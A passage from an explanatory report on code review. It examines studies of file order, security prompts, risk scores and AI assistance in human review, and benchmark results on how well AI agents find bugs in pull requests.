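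They also used a hurdle model, in which the estimate for the number of files in a pull request was −0.0915. This means that each additional file multiplies any one file's odds of getting a comment by about 0.91. Ten additional files multiply those odds by e^(−0.915), or about 0.40.

Suppose a file in a five-file pull request has a 30% chance of getting a comment. Its odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. In a fifteen-file pull request, the same file's odds would be 0.43 × 0.40, or about 0.17. That is a probability of 0.17/1.17, or about 15%, which is half the original chance.

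If every file in a pull request had the same chance of getting a comment, reviewers would comment on 1.5 files out of five and about 2.2 out of fifteen. With 25 files, each file's chance would be about 6%, and reviewers would comment on about 1.6 of them. According to the model, reviewers spread their comments more thinly as a pull request grows, and eventually they comment on no more files than they would in a small one. The exact numbers for very large pull requests depend on the model's assumption that every additional file has the same effect.

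Part of this decline surely has causes other than inattention. The model includes the number of files and whether the file later needed a bug fix, but not the number of changed lines, the kind of file or the number of reviewers. If a developer renames a function that 25 files use, most of those files have a one-word change and need no comment. A reviewer may also write one comment that applies to ten files. Some objections never appear in the records. A reader of Shape of Code described the common practice of walking over to the author of an oversized pull request and telling them to split it up.

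Even so, the decline is steep enough that it is reasonable to suspect a lack of attention. Benchmarks can directly test whether an AI reviewer finds bugs as reliably in a large change as in a small one.

### Do late files have more bugs?

Rahman and colleagues tried to find out whether files that appear late in a review, which get fewer comments, also have more bugs left in them. They checked whether the next pull request to change each file contained a bug fix for it. The share of files with such a fix rose from 56.7% at the first position to 61.5% at the thirtieth. They conclude that file order measurably affects how well review works.

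The association is tiny, with a correlation of 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation in which files later needed a fix. Files with a later fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. With 756,814 file instances, almost any difference would be statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is modest but argue that small effects add up over thousands of pull requests. That argument is fair if position causes the difference, but there are several reasons in their data to doubt that it does.

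The loose labelling rule marks 57% of file instances as buggy, but the analysis includes only files that a later pull request changed again. Judging by their sizes, the pull requests contained at least 1.7 million changed files, fewer than half of which are in the analysis. The files marked as buggy would therefore be at most about 26% of all changed files.

Position is also confounded with size, since only a pull request with at least thirty files has a thirtieth file. In pull requests with more than twenty files, over 59% of the files counted as buggy regardless of position, so size alone might explain about half of the rise from 56.7% to 61.5%. A model of later bugs that included both position and size could separate the two, but Rahman and colleagues report each relationship separately.

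A file's position is also related to what the file does, because files are ordered by path and paths reflect their purpose. When a developer fixes a bug in `Discount.java`, it is good practice to add a case to `DiscountTest.java` in the same commit to catch the bug if it returns. The labelling rule would then count both files as buggy, although nothing was wrong with the test. Since tests tend to come late, this could make late files look worse even if reviewers had read everything with equal care. Rahman and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis on program code alone, which they selected by file extension. But this check doesn't remove tests, because they usually have the same extension as the code they test.

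Bias could also hide some of the harm done by a late position. Rahman and colleagues point out that files early in the alphabet may have more bugs because they are core files, which many others depend on. Random errors in the labels would also make a real effect look smaller, as would the many reviewers who don't follow the list. A correlation of 0.022 therefore doesn't prove that order is harmless. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is better evidence of harm because it moved the same bug from the first file to the last.

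### The dip at ten files

Oddly, files in pull requests with exactly ten files needed later bug fixes less often than files in much smaller or larger ones. The share that needed a fix was 35.1% in pull requests with ten files, compared with more than 60% in those with two or three and over 59% in those with more than twenty.

Rahman and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A very small pull request may not give the reviewer enough context to judge the change, and a very large one is too much to take in, so medium-sized pull requests are safest. They warn teams against aiming for exactly ten files.

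The explanation is possible but hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The chance that a file gets a comment falls steadily as the number of files grows, so reviewers don't visibly pay more attention to medium-sized changes. The drop of about 25 percentage points is also far larger than the other effects in the study, and readers should not cope that much better with ten files than with three.

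The dip seems at least as likely to come from a peculiarity of the data. For example, if a few busy projects routinely updated the same ten files for every release, each update would usually be followed by another update rather than a bug fix, and the rule would label those files clean. One could test this conjecture by checking whether the dip appears in most projects or just a few. Small pull requests may look risky because many of them are probably bug fixes themselves, in troublesome files that soon need another fix.

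On this evidence, teams have no good reason to make their small pull requests bigger. The result doesn't support the 200-to-400-line rule either, because it is based on file counts rather than line counts, and a ten-file change can have twenty lines or two thousand.

### Why commented files were not safer

Files that were later fixed were slightly more likely to have received at least one review comment. Rahman and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.12, or 1.17 after adjusting for the size of the pull request. They call this an attention-effectiveness gap, meaning that visible review activity doesn't necessarily prevent defects.

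Comments could still be useful, because difficult code attracts both comments and bugs. Suppose difficult files have an 80% chance of needing a fix later, which a reviewer's comments reduce to 70%, while easy files have a 50% chance and rarely get comments. Files with comments would then need fixes more often than files without them, 70% against about 50%, even though the comments had prevented bugs. Measuring the effect of comments would require comparing equally difficult files with and without them, and the model includes no measure of difficulty.

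A team that judges an AI reviewer by its comment history can make the same mistake. If the reviewer comments mainly on difficult files, those files may later have more bugs than the rest even when its comments are helpful.

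## Experiments on what human reviewers find and miss

Review records show only some of what reviewers miss. Experiments with planted bugs show more, because researchers can change one condition, such as the order of the files or the reviewer's instructions, and count how many people still find the same bug.

### The same bug in the first file and in the last

The code in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues resembles the discount feature in the example shop. One of its five files calculates a discount from a customer's membership level. According to the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checks whether the level is greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. This is a corner-case bug, which appears only at the edge of a range. Another file sets shipping costs by country. The lines for the UK lack the `break` statement that should end them,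 so the program continues into the rule for unlisted countries and doubles the charge.

The researchers swapped the discount file at the top of the list with the shipping file at the bottom by renaming them, so the list stayed in alphabetical order. They asked participants to review as they normally would and did not mention the planted bugs.

The "64% lower odds" of detection in the last file refers to the discount bug, which 18 of 50 people found there, compared with 34 of 56 when it was in the first file. The figure was similar, at 62%, in a model that also included experience, reviewing time and interruptions. Neither programming nor reviewing experience clearly predicted who found the bug.

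The difference was smaller for the missing `break`, which 26 of 50 people (52%) found in the first file and 24 of 56 (43%) found in the last. That difference could easily be chance. The experiment is too small to show that position matters only for bugs that take some thought. For the missing `break`, a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.1 for the odds ratio in favour of the first file. That range includes the corner-case bug's odds ratio of 2.75, so position may matter just as much for both bugs.

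The viewing times show a clearer pattern. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, which is 29% less. The gap appeared in both groups, so one file being more interesting can't explain it. Participants may have spent some of the extra time getting oriented, since the review opens on the first file.

73% of participants said the position of the corner-case bug had made no difference to whether they found it. They can't know how they would have done with the other order, but their answers suggest that reviewers won't notice the effect and correct for it themselves.

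### Declining attention and limited memory

File order can have this effect only if reviewers roughly follow it. Bacchelli (2022), a co-author of the experiment, cites earlier work in which more than half of reviews began with the file shown first. In almost 40% of moves between files, the reviewer went to the next file in the list.

Fregnan and colleagues propose two explanations for the effect but test neither. One is attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a series. The other is working memory, the limited short-term store people use while carrying out a task. Reviewers may fill it with details from the early files and have little left for the last ones. The remedies would probably differ. A break might restore attention, but a reviewer short of working memory needs to keep fewer things in mind at once.

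*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 participants. People with a larger working memory were better at finding delocalised defects, which a reviewer can recognise only by combining pieces of code from separate places. In the shop, for example, `Discount.java` might return a discount as 10 while the checkout page expects 0.10, though each file looks correct by itself. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other kinds of defect.

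This supports the memory explanation in general but doesn't fit the corner-case bug very well. The documentation and the faulty condition are a few lines apart in the same file, and the researchers had kept links between distant files to a minimum, so participants had little to remember from one file to the next. Declining attention seems a more likely reason for missing that bug. One participant who missed it said, "I didn't read the JavaDoc carefully enough", referring to the documentation above the code. A participant who found the missing `break` said that they check for one in every such block because they had forgotten it in their own code before. A habit like that may be less affected by a drop in attention than careful reading is.

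### Security flaws and what a warning changes

Reviewers can also read the right lines and still miss the problem. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants, mostly software developers, to review a feature for managing employees' vacations. The code failed to check a user's input. In one version, the input was text that went into a database query, which allows SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands instead of ordinary text. In the other, it was a quantity, and a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

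Although both flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity. People were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. The paper describes it as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the odds ratio.

The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, only 7 did. The warning therefore helped mainly with SQL injection, which many developers already knew about. After the second look, 60 of the 146 participants still had not found the vulnerability in their code. The change also contained an ordinary bug, and eight people said they had mistaken it for the vulnerability.

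Some people might have found the flaw on a second look even without a warning, and there was no comparison group to test this. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by assigning 150 people to four sets of instructions before they began. The code change they reviewed registered users on a website and had two flaws: it wrote passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be insecure.

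| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the passwords in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Simply telling reviewers to focus on security had a large effect, and the checklists added no clear benefit. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but this is again an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the three groups with a security focus found 54% of what they could have found, about four and a half times the 12% found in an ordinary review.

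Answers from those who reviewed without the instruction help explain why. The only one who noticed the passwords in the log worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of logging. Others said they had been thinking about structure and readability, and three did not consider finding the MD5 flaw their responsibility. Developers said something similar about build files, which many leave to a specialist.

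The researchers couldn't measure whether people who looked for security flaws missed other bugs, because they had removed every other problem they could find from the code. The earlier experiment weakly suggests that they might, since nobody reported the ordinary bug for the first time when looking again after the warning. But those reviewers may have thought that the researchers no longer wanted to hear about it. The benefit of focusing on security may be smaller in daily work, where most changes contain no vulnerability and a standing instruction to look for one could soon become routine.

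### Putting the most important files first

In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction and Its Impact*, Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) ran the reordering test that Bouraffa and colleagues describe, with 29 experienced developers at a company. The researchers used real changes that the company had already reviewed, so they knew which files had needed a comment or a revision. They called these files hot spots and put them first, so the order came from actual review results rather than a model's predictions.

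Most participants reviewed two changes of five files each, one in the usual alphabetical order and one with the hot spots first. With hot spots first, the average review had 2.9 comments instead of 2.3, the 23% increase mentioned earlier. That increase amounts to 12 comments, which a few talkative reviewers could have produced. The median review took 11.4 minutes in both cases. Reviewers commented on 29% of hot-spot files (23 of 80) when those files came first, compared with 20% (18 of 88) in alphabetical order. Even with the files known to have needed work at the top, reviewers did not comment on about 70% of them.

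The later files got less attention in return. Comments on the first two files rose from 28 to 53, while comments on the last two fell from 25 to 9. In three of the 27 reviews with the new order, a participant complained that a C++ header file was missing and withdrew the comment after finding it further down. (A header file declares what another file contains, so reviewers expect to see the two together.)

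Moving attention away from the last files could do harm if those files contain bugs. A hot spot is a file in which earlier reviewers noticed something or the author later changed something. If everyone missed a bug in a test or a workflow file, that file wouldn't count as a hot spot and would move towards the bottom. A tool that learns its order from past reviews could therefore reproduce their gaps and widen them. It would also make ordinary mistakes. The models that Olewicki and colleagues trained to predict hot spots had median F1 scores of 40% to 62%, where F1 combines the share of real hot spots found with the share of predicted hot spots that were real.

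Teams could also counter the neglect of tests by reviewing them before production code. Judging by the position experiment, reviewers who start with the tests should find more of the problems in them. But they would reach the production code later, perhaps with less attention left, and a missed bug there usually matters more. A fair trial of test-first review therefore has to count the bugs found in both the tests and the production code.

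### Risk scores and smaller changes

Another approach is to keep the file order and show reviewers where trouble has occurred before. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built a tool called Gherald that displays risk scores for a change's author, files and methods (named blocks of code within a file). An author's score is higher if they have done little work on the project or on these files. A file's score comes from this formula, in which older changes and bugs count for less:

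risk = log(recent changes + 2) × (recent bugs + 1) / (recent changes − recent bugs + 1)

For a file with five recent changes, the fraction is 4/3 if there were three recent bugs and 1/6 if there were none, so the first score is eight times the second. Gherald then compares a change's scores with those of other changes from the previous six months.

In the experiment, 48 people reviewed three small changes to a Java library, 26 of them with the scores and 22 without. Reviewers with the scores found an average of 30% of the known defects, compared with 12% for the others. Of the 26 with the scores, 13 found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the other 22. Yu and colleagues class the effect on defects found as small. Reviewers with the scores also found more defects per hour, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

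The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak. The researchers had calculated that they needed 106 participants but had fewer than half that many. They also used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, and got a p-value of 0.03. A two-sided test, which also checks whether the scores did harm, would give about 0.06.

A risk score doesn't show what the problem is, either. Some participants reviewed a change involving hexadecimal or octal numbers, which are less familiar ways to write numbers in code. Only 4 of these 16 people found any known defect, compared with 14 of the other 32. As with the security warnings, a hint to look harder probably helps people most if they would recognise the problem. The scores could also mislead reviewers, because they make a careful newcomer look risky and a file with unnoticed bugs look safe.

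The usual advice is to split up large changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 28 developers and students, who reviewed two changes to a small arcade game written in Java. One change gave an enemy character new behaviour, and the other reorganised existing code. Half of the participants received both changes in a single pull request, and the other half received them in separate pull requests. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects.

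Splitting did not help people find more defects. The 14 people with the combined pull request found 20 in total, and the 14 with separate ones found 17, a difference well within chance. But false alarms fell from six to one, which was statistically significant. The median review took about 14 minutes with the combined pull request and 13 with separate ones, which is no clear difference. Having to switch between pull requests may have delayed the second discovery, which took a median of 375 seconds with separate pull requests and 222 with the combined one. However, only six people in each group found a second defect, and the difference could be chance.

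A change of 100 lines is a weak test of splitting, because most reviewers can get through it without losing track, and the advice to split is meant for much larger changes. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, summarised by di Biase and colleagues, students did better on review tasks with separated changes than with combined ones, in a similar amount of time. The published version of *The effects of change decomposition on code review* also cites Baum and colleagues' finding that reviewers perform significantly better on small changes. Comparing small changes with large ones can't show what happens when a team splits one large change into several, because somebody still has to review them all and notice the bugs that depend on how they fit together.

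### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Review comments direct attention more precisely than file order or risk scores, since each one points to particular lines. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) studied how seeing an existing comment about a bug affects a reviewer. Fregnan and colleagues summarise the result of the experiment, which had 85 participants, as showing that the comment served as a reminder of a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for. It didn't lead participants to look for more bugs of the same kind and overlook the rest.

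Giving reviewers a complete AI review to start from had a less welcome effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short Java or Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch. For others, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, extend or discard. In a third condition, they started from a review that covered every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was automatically generated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

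| Result | No starting review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, mean | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but most of the additional ones were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and other problems that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The two raters often disagreed by a point, so the exact averages matter less than their order. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of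 base 16.

The median of 50% in both conditions is surprising, because GPT-4's reviews already contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. If the developers had also searched as thoroughly as they did without help, and found half of the remaining 58%, the total would have been about 71%. The expected total is somewhat lower, because people and GPT-4 tend to spot the same easy problems. But Tufano and colleagues report that developers found hardly any planted problems beyond those in the AI review. They kept an average of 89% of its points and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Different reviewers of the same program therefore commented on much the same parts of the code, whereas those who worked without an AI review spread their comments more widely.

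Tests of an AI reviewer alone can't detect this kind of shift in attention. If people stop searching beyond the AI's comments, they will also miss the problems it missed. Yang and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason not to trust AI-written reviews too much, but the experiment is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The estimated odds ratio for finding a planted problem with GPT-4's help is 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.

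The AI reviews did not save developers time. Developers took longer on average in both conditions that included an AI review, though the differences were not statistically significant, and they were about equally confident in all three conditions. They still had to read each point in the AI review and check it against the code, even when every point was correct.

GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, and it worked from a one-sentence prompt. A current model would miss fewer serious problems, so it would matter less if people looked no further. The condition with the complete review only partly imitates such a model. That review covered every planted problem, so the condition can't show whether people would catch a serious bug that a very good AI reviewer missed. They might be even less likely to look for one after seeing the AI get everything else right.

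Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI review only after they have written their own. That should keep their search for problems independent, though it would give them more to read at the end. The experiment did not test this approach.

### Code that carries an AI label

Believing that AI wrote the code can influence a reviewer even before an AI comments on it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker followed their gaze. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passages carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the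 results.

Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label. For a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, the label added about 5 seconds, or a third. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference to the time spent on very short passages.

They did not appear to read more closely, though. Short saccades, the eyes' quick jumps between resting points, suggest careful reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Saccade length was practically the same with and without the label, even though many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Others said they had treated all the code alike, but they too tended to give the labelled parts some extra attention.

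The title's "same scrutiny" is based on the assumption that the length of these jumps measures thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length but may well understand it better. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful. The extra time may also have had little to do with distrust. The label highlighted the code on screen, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, some moving back and forth to check whether the code matched the prompt.

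Khojah and colleagues left out tests so that participants would concentrate on understanding the code. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had produced the change. If the same happens with today's AI-written code, labelling it as such could draw more attention to tests, which reviewers usually neglect when production code is in the same change.

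## Benchmark tests of AI reviewers

A benchmark gives every AI reviewer the same code changes to review and scores what each one finds. Many benchmarks treat human reviewers' comments as the right answers. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 papers from 2015 to 2025 and criticized existing datasets for giving little insight into which reviewing skills they test. Human comments are an especially poor standard for studying what human reviewers overlook, because an AI reviewer that reproduced them perfectly would miss the same problems, and one that found additional problems would get no credit for them.

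CRBugBench scores agents on bugs that developers confirmed and fixed, including bugs that human reviewers had missed. Based on research on human reviewers, Yang and colleagues expected that large changes, mixed changes and bugs that depend on distant code would be hard for agents too.

### How the tasks were made

The 1,000 public tasks come from 98 popular GitHub repositories in five programming languages. Half involve bugs that reviewers caught before the merge. To find them, the researchers started with 1.4 million review threads and discarded comments that were very short, rejected, written by bots or the author of the change, or made on files other than source code. They sampled 90 of the remaining threads from each repository, and a language model removed those that weren't about bugs, which left 865 bugs.

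The other half involve escaped defects. The researchers started with 195,075 pull requests that looked like bug fixes and kept those that closed a properly described issue. They used the SZZ algorithm to trace each bug to the pull request that introduced it. After further sampling and filtering, 689 bugs remained. The final benchmark has 500 tasks of each kind.

The agent gets the version of the change that the reviewer commented on if the bug was caught in review, or the last version before the merge if it escaped. The researchers deleted all later history from the repository so that an agent couldn't look up the fix. They also restricted internet access, but evidently not completely, because one agent fetched about 25 archived web pages to test a video downloader. An AI-assisted audit of the action logs found no cheating, but the models may have seen these public repositories, including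 the fixes, in training.

Three language models then judge, by majority vote, whether any of the agent's findings describes the known bug. The researchers labelled 40 reviews themselves to check the judges. Agreement was 0.89, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The same procedure produced 800 more tasks from two proprietary repositories at a large company. These repositories average over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones, and their code was certainly not in the models' training data.

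### From 47.7% to 71.9% in five months

The best agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and had a recall at 5 of 71.9% on the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, reached 47.7% with the same software and review prompt. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so 71.9% is no longer the best AI reviewers can do.

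Much of the improvement comes from longer lists of findings. Opus 4.6 reported about 2.3 findings per review and Opus 5 about 6.3. The top finding was the known bug in 36% of reviews by Opus 4.6 and 42% by Opus 5, a gain of six percentage points rather than 24. A team that reads only the first finding would see much less improvement than one that reads five.

The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* found only about a third of known defects, but that benchmark tested older models. All its systems except the commercial agent reviewed the diff without exploring the repository. Its main results cover just 174 tasks, all in Python, and 63 of them are from the web framework Django.

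On the proprietary tasks, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks, and Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The rest may be partly due to unfamiliar business rules, the size of the repositories, or models having seen the public code in training. The benchmark can't separate these causes, but a company with a large private code base shouldn't expect an AI reviewer to match its public score.

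### Large, mixed and bug-fixing changes

To find which conditions make bugs harder for agents to detect, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the results from all the models, adjusting for the model and for whether the bug had escaped human review. The last column of the table shows how each odds ratio would change an agent's chance of finding a bug from a baseline of 60%.

| Condition | Odds ratio | A 60% chance becomes |
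|---|---|---|
| Diff larger by one standard deviation (log scale) | 0.591 | 47% |
| One more kind of file in the change | 0.795 | 54% |
| Bug-fixing change, compared with a new feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.621 | 80% |
| Severe bug | 1.906 | 74% |
| Usability bug, compared with a functional one | 0.454 | 41% |

Agents therefore have trouble with large changes, as human reviewers do. The researchers also tested whether each condition affects people and agents differently, and they report differences by kind of bug but not by diff size. That fits with agents inheriting people's difficulty with large changes, but it doesn't show that size affects both equally.

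The result for mixed changes matters for the shop's pull request, which contains production code, a test, a build file and a workflow file. If each of the three additional kinds of file has the same effect, the odds of finding a bug are 0.795³ times, or about half, those for a change of the same size that contains only production code. The odds ratio mostly describes bugs in source code that are harder to find when the change includes other kinds of file, so it isn't evidence that agents neglect the test or the build file.

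Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may do badly on bug fixes because they focus on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. Another possibility is that bug fixes tend to touch difficult code, where new bugs are hard to spot. The regression adjusts for the size of the change but includes no direct measure of the code's difficulty. Neither programming language nor repository size had a clear effect.

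Large diffs might also lower the score without making agents less careful. The standard prompt limits agents to reporting important problems, and most models listed just two or three findings per review. A large change is likely to contain more bugs, so a short list will leave more of them out, perhaps including the one the benchmark checks for.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much steeper decline in a test of five cheaper models. The F1 score of the best one, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 0.657 on diffs under 10 lines and 0.043 on diffs over 150. This is much weaker evidence than the regression in CRBugBench. Of the 150 samples, 100 were short pieces of code with artificial bugs, while the long diffs came from real projects, where the researchers automatically marked the lines changed by a fix as the bug's location. The decline could therefore be due to the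 switch from artificial to real code as much as to size. One of the paper's tables also reports lower recall for two models' combined findings than for one of the models alone, which shouldn't be possible if the combination keeps every finding.

### Thin attention or poor diagnosis?

Action logs from six leading models show that agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported something about that file in 80.2% and found the bug in 56.2%. If each of these groups of runs contains the next, the agent never opened the file in about 10% of the runs that missed the bug. In another 35% it opened the file but reported nothing about it, and in the remaining 55% it reported a different problem in that file.

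Yang and colleagues conclude that the failures come from misjudging code rather than from not finding the right file. In several tasks they examined, the agent clearly had the relevant code and misjudged it. In one from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. This resembles the corner-case bug in the human experiment, which reviewers could catch only by checking the documentation against the code. An agent's trust in an author's description is also a security problem, discussed in a later section. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

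However, opening a file is a weak sign of attention, especially since the agent has to read the changed lines in the diff anyway. A better test is to make the same model do more work. This should help a lot if the model missed a bug because it stopped too soon, but little if it lacks the knowledge to recognise the bug.

More work did help a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its detection rate rose from about 36% at the lowest reasoning setting to 57% at the highest, at 23 times the cost. Among the leading models, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had ended by turn 17, while half of Opus 5's had ended by turn 35. Opus 5 also ran code a little more often, which occasionally mattered. In one task, it installed the development tools and proved that a library file was missing from the finished program.

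Asking for a more comprehensive review was a cheaper way to get more out of some models. The revised prompt encouraged agents to explore further and report more, then rank the results.

| Model and set-up | Recall at 5, bugs caught in review | Recall at 5, escaped defects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard prompt | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, five reviews merged into one | 70.4% | 53.6% |
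| GPT-5.6 Sol, with sub-agents | 61.9% | 55.0% |
| Opus 5, standard prompt | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Opus 5, comprehensive prompt | 79.9% | 62.4% |

For Sol, the comprehensive prompt worked at least as well as merging five independent reviews, which cost more than five times as much as a single standard review. The prompt did not help Opus 5, which already produced long lists. Yang and colleagues think that newer models have learned this behaviour in training, so a prompt that helps one model may not help its successor.

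The sub-agent set-up, in which one agent hands parts of the search to others, found more of the bugs that people had missed and fewer of those they had caught. With 500 tasks of each kind and one run per task, this could be partly chance. The test would be worth repeating, though, because a reviewer that is good at finding what people miss is more useful than its average score suggests.

Evidence from outside pull requests more strongly suggests that agents miss bugs when their attention is spread thin. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to look for bugs in whole repositories. It took snapshots of 20 projects from January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When Claude Sonnet 5 searched each repository in a single session, it reported only 86 bugs in total and found 0.6% of the known ones. Dividing the files into 740 small sets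 and starting a new session for each raised recall to 5.3% with a minimal prompt and 7.9% with background information on the project.

The agent could have opened every file in the single session too, so lack of access doesn't explain the low figure. It may have examined too little, or examined a lot but stopped after reporting a handful of bugs. A pull request with five files is a much smaller job than a whole repository, and splitting it up might help much less. Splitting it could also make it harder to find bugs that depend on how the files fit together.

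Results from both benchmarks suggest that too little attention and poor diagnosis each cause a substantial share of missed bugs. Longer searches recover some bugs, but even the best agent got the diagnosis wrong in about one run in six after reporting something about the right file. Human reviewers miss bugs in both ways too, but a team can get more attention from an agent by changing a setting.

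### How far AI and human blind spots overlap

Since half of the public tasks contain bugs that reviewers caught and half contain bugs that they missed, the results show whether agents miss the same ones. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Applied to the 1,000 tasks, those percentages give this table:

| | Opus 5 found it | Opus 5 missed it | Total |
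|---|---|---|---|
| People caught it | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| People missed it | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

Together, people and Opus 5 found 821 of the 1,000 bugs (398 + 102 + 321), or 82.1%. Opus 5 found most of the bugs that human reviewers missed, so it doesn't simply miss the same bugs they do.

Opus 5 was still somewhat more likely to miss bugs that people had missed. It found 398 of the 500 bugs that people had caught and 321 of the 500 that they had not, an odds ratio of about 2.2. Opus 5 and people both missed 179 bugs, compared with about 140 if the human result had made no difference. The overlap was about as strong for the older Opus 4.6, with an odds ratio of 2.5, even though that model found far fewer bugs overall.

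Some of this overlap may come from how the tasks were made. SZZ sometimes traces a bug to the wrong pull request, and no reviewer can find a bug in a change that didn't introduce it. This problem affects only the escaped defects, which also come from code that reviewers had already cleared of easy bugs. A shared blind spot would produce the same pattern, and so would bugs that are hard for anyone to find.

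The comparison of 71.9% for the agent with 50% for people is even less secure, because the researchers chose to include equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. They report that their pipeline turned up similar numbers of each, but its sampling and filtering affect those numbers. If people catch a share *h* of the bugs that eventually come to light, and Opus 5 keeps the same recall on each kind, then:

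Opus 5 alone = 0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*)

Both together = *h* + 0.642(1 − *h*)

If *h* is 30%, Opus 5 alone would find 69% of the bugs, and people and Opus 5 together would find 75%. If *h* is 80%, Opus 5 would find 77%, slightly fewer than people, and together they would find 93%. The agent finds more bugs than people only if people catch less than about 76% of them. A team with thorough reviewers could therefore benefit from adding an agent, even if replacing people with one would be a mistake.

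The combined figures also depend on people searching as carefully as before and never dismissing a correct finding. In the experiment with GPT-4's reviews, people found hardly any planted problems beyond those in the AI review, so 82.1% is closer to an upper limit for these two reviewers than to a forecast.

The benchmark includes only bugs that someone has found. If people and agents both miss some kind of bug, and users haven't run into it either, it can't appear anywhere in the table.

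### Different reviewers find different kinds of bug

In CRBugBench, people did relatively better on maintainability and relatively worse on severe bugs. They were also worse at catching reliability problems, with an odds ratio of 0.591. The way the tasks were collected may explain part of the maintainability result, but it doesn't explain why agents found severe bugs more easily than minor ones, since that comparison is within the agents' own results. The stronger models tested in *CR-Bench-v2* also found more severe defects more easily. When GPT-5.2 could revise its review, it found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones.

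Paina and colleagues compared what agents report with what maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failing to handle a kind of input the program should accept made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. In the shop, an agent might readily notice that `Discount.java` uses "greater than" instead of "at least", but be less likely to notice that the code never handles gift cards.

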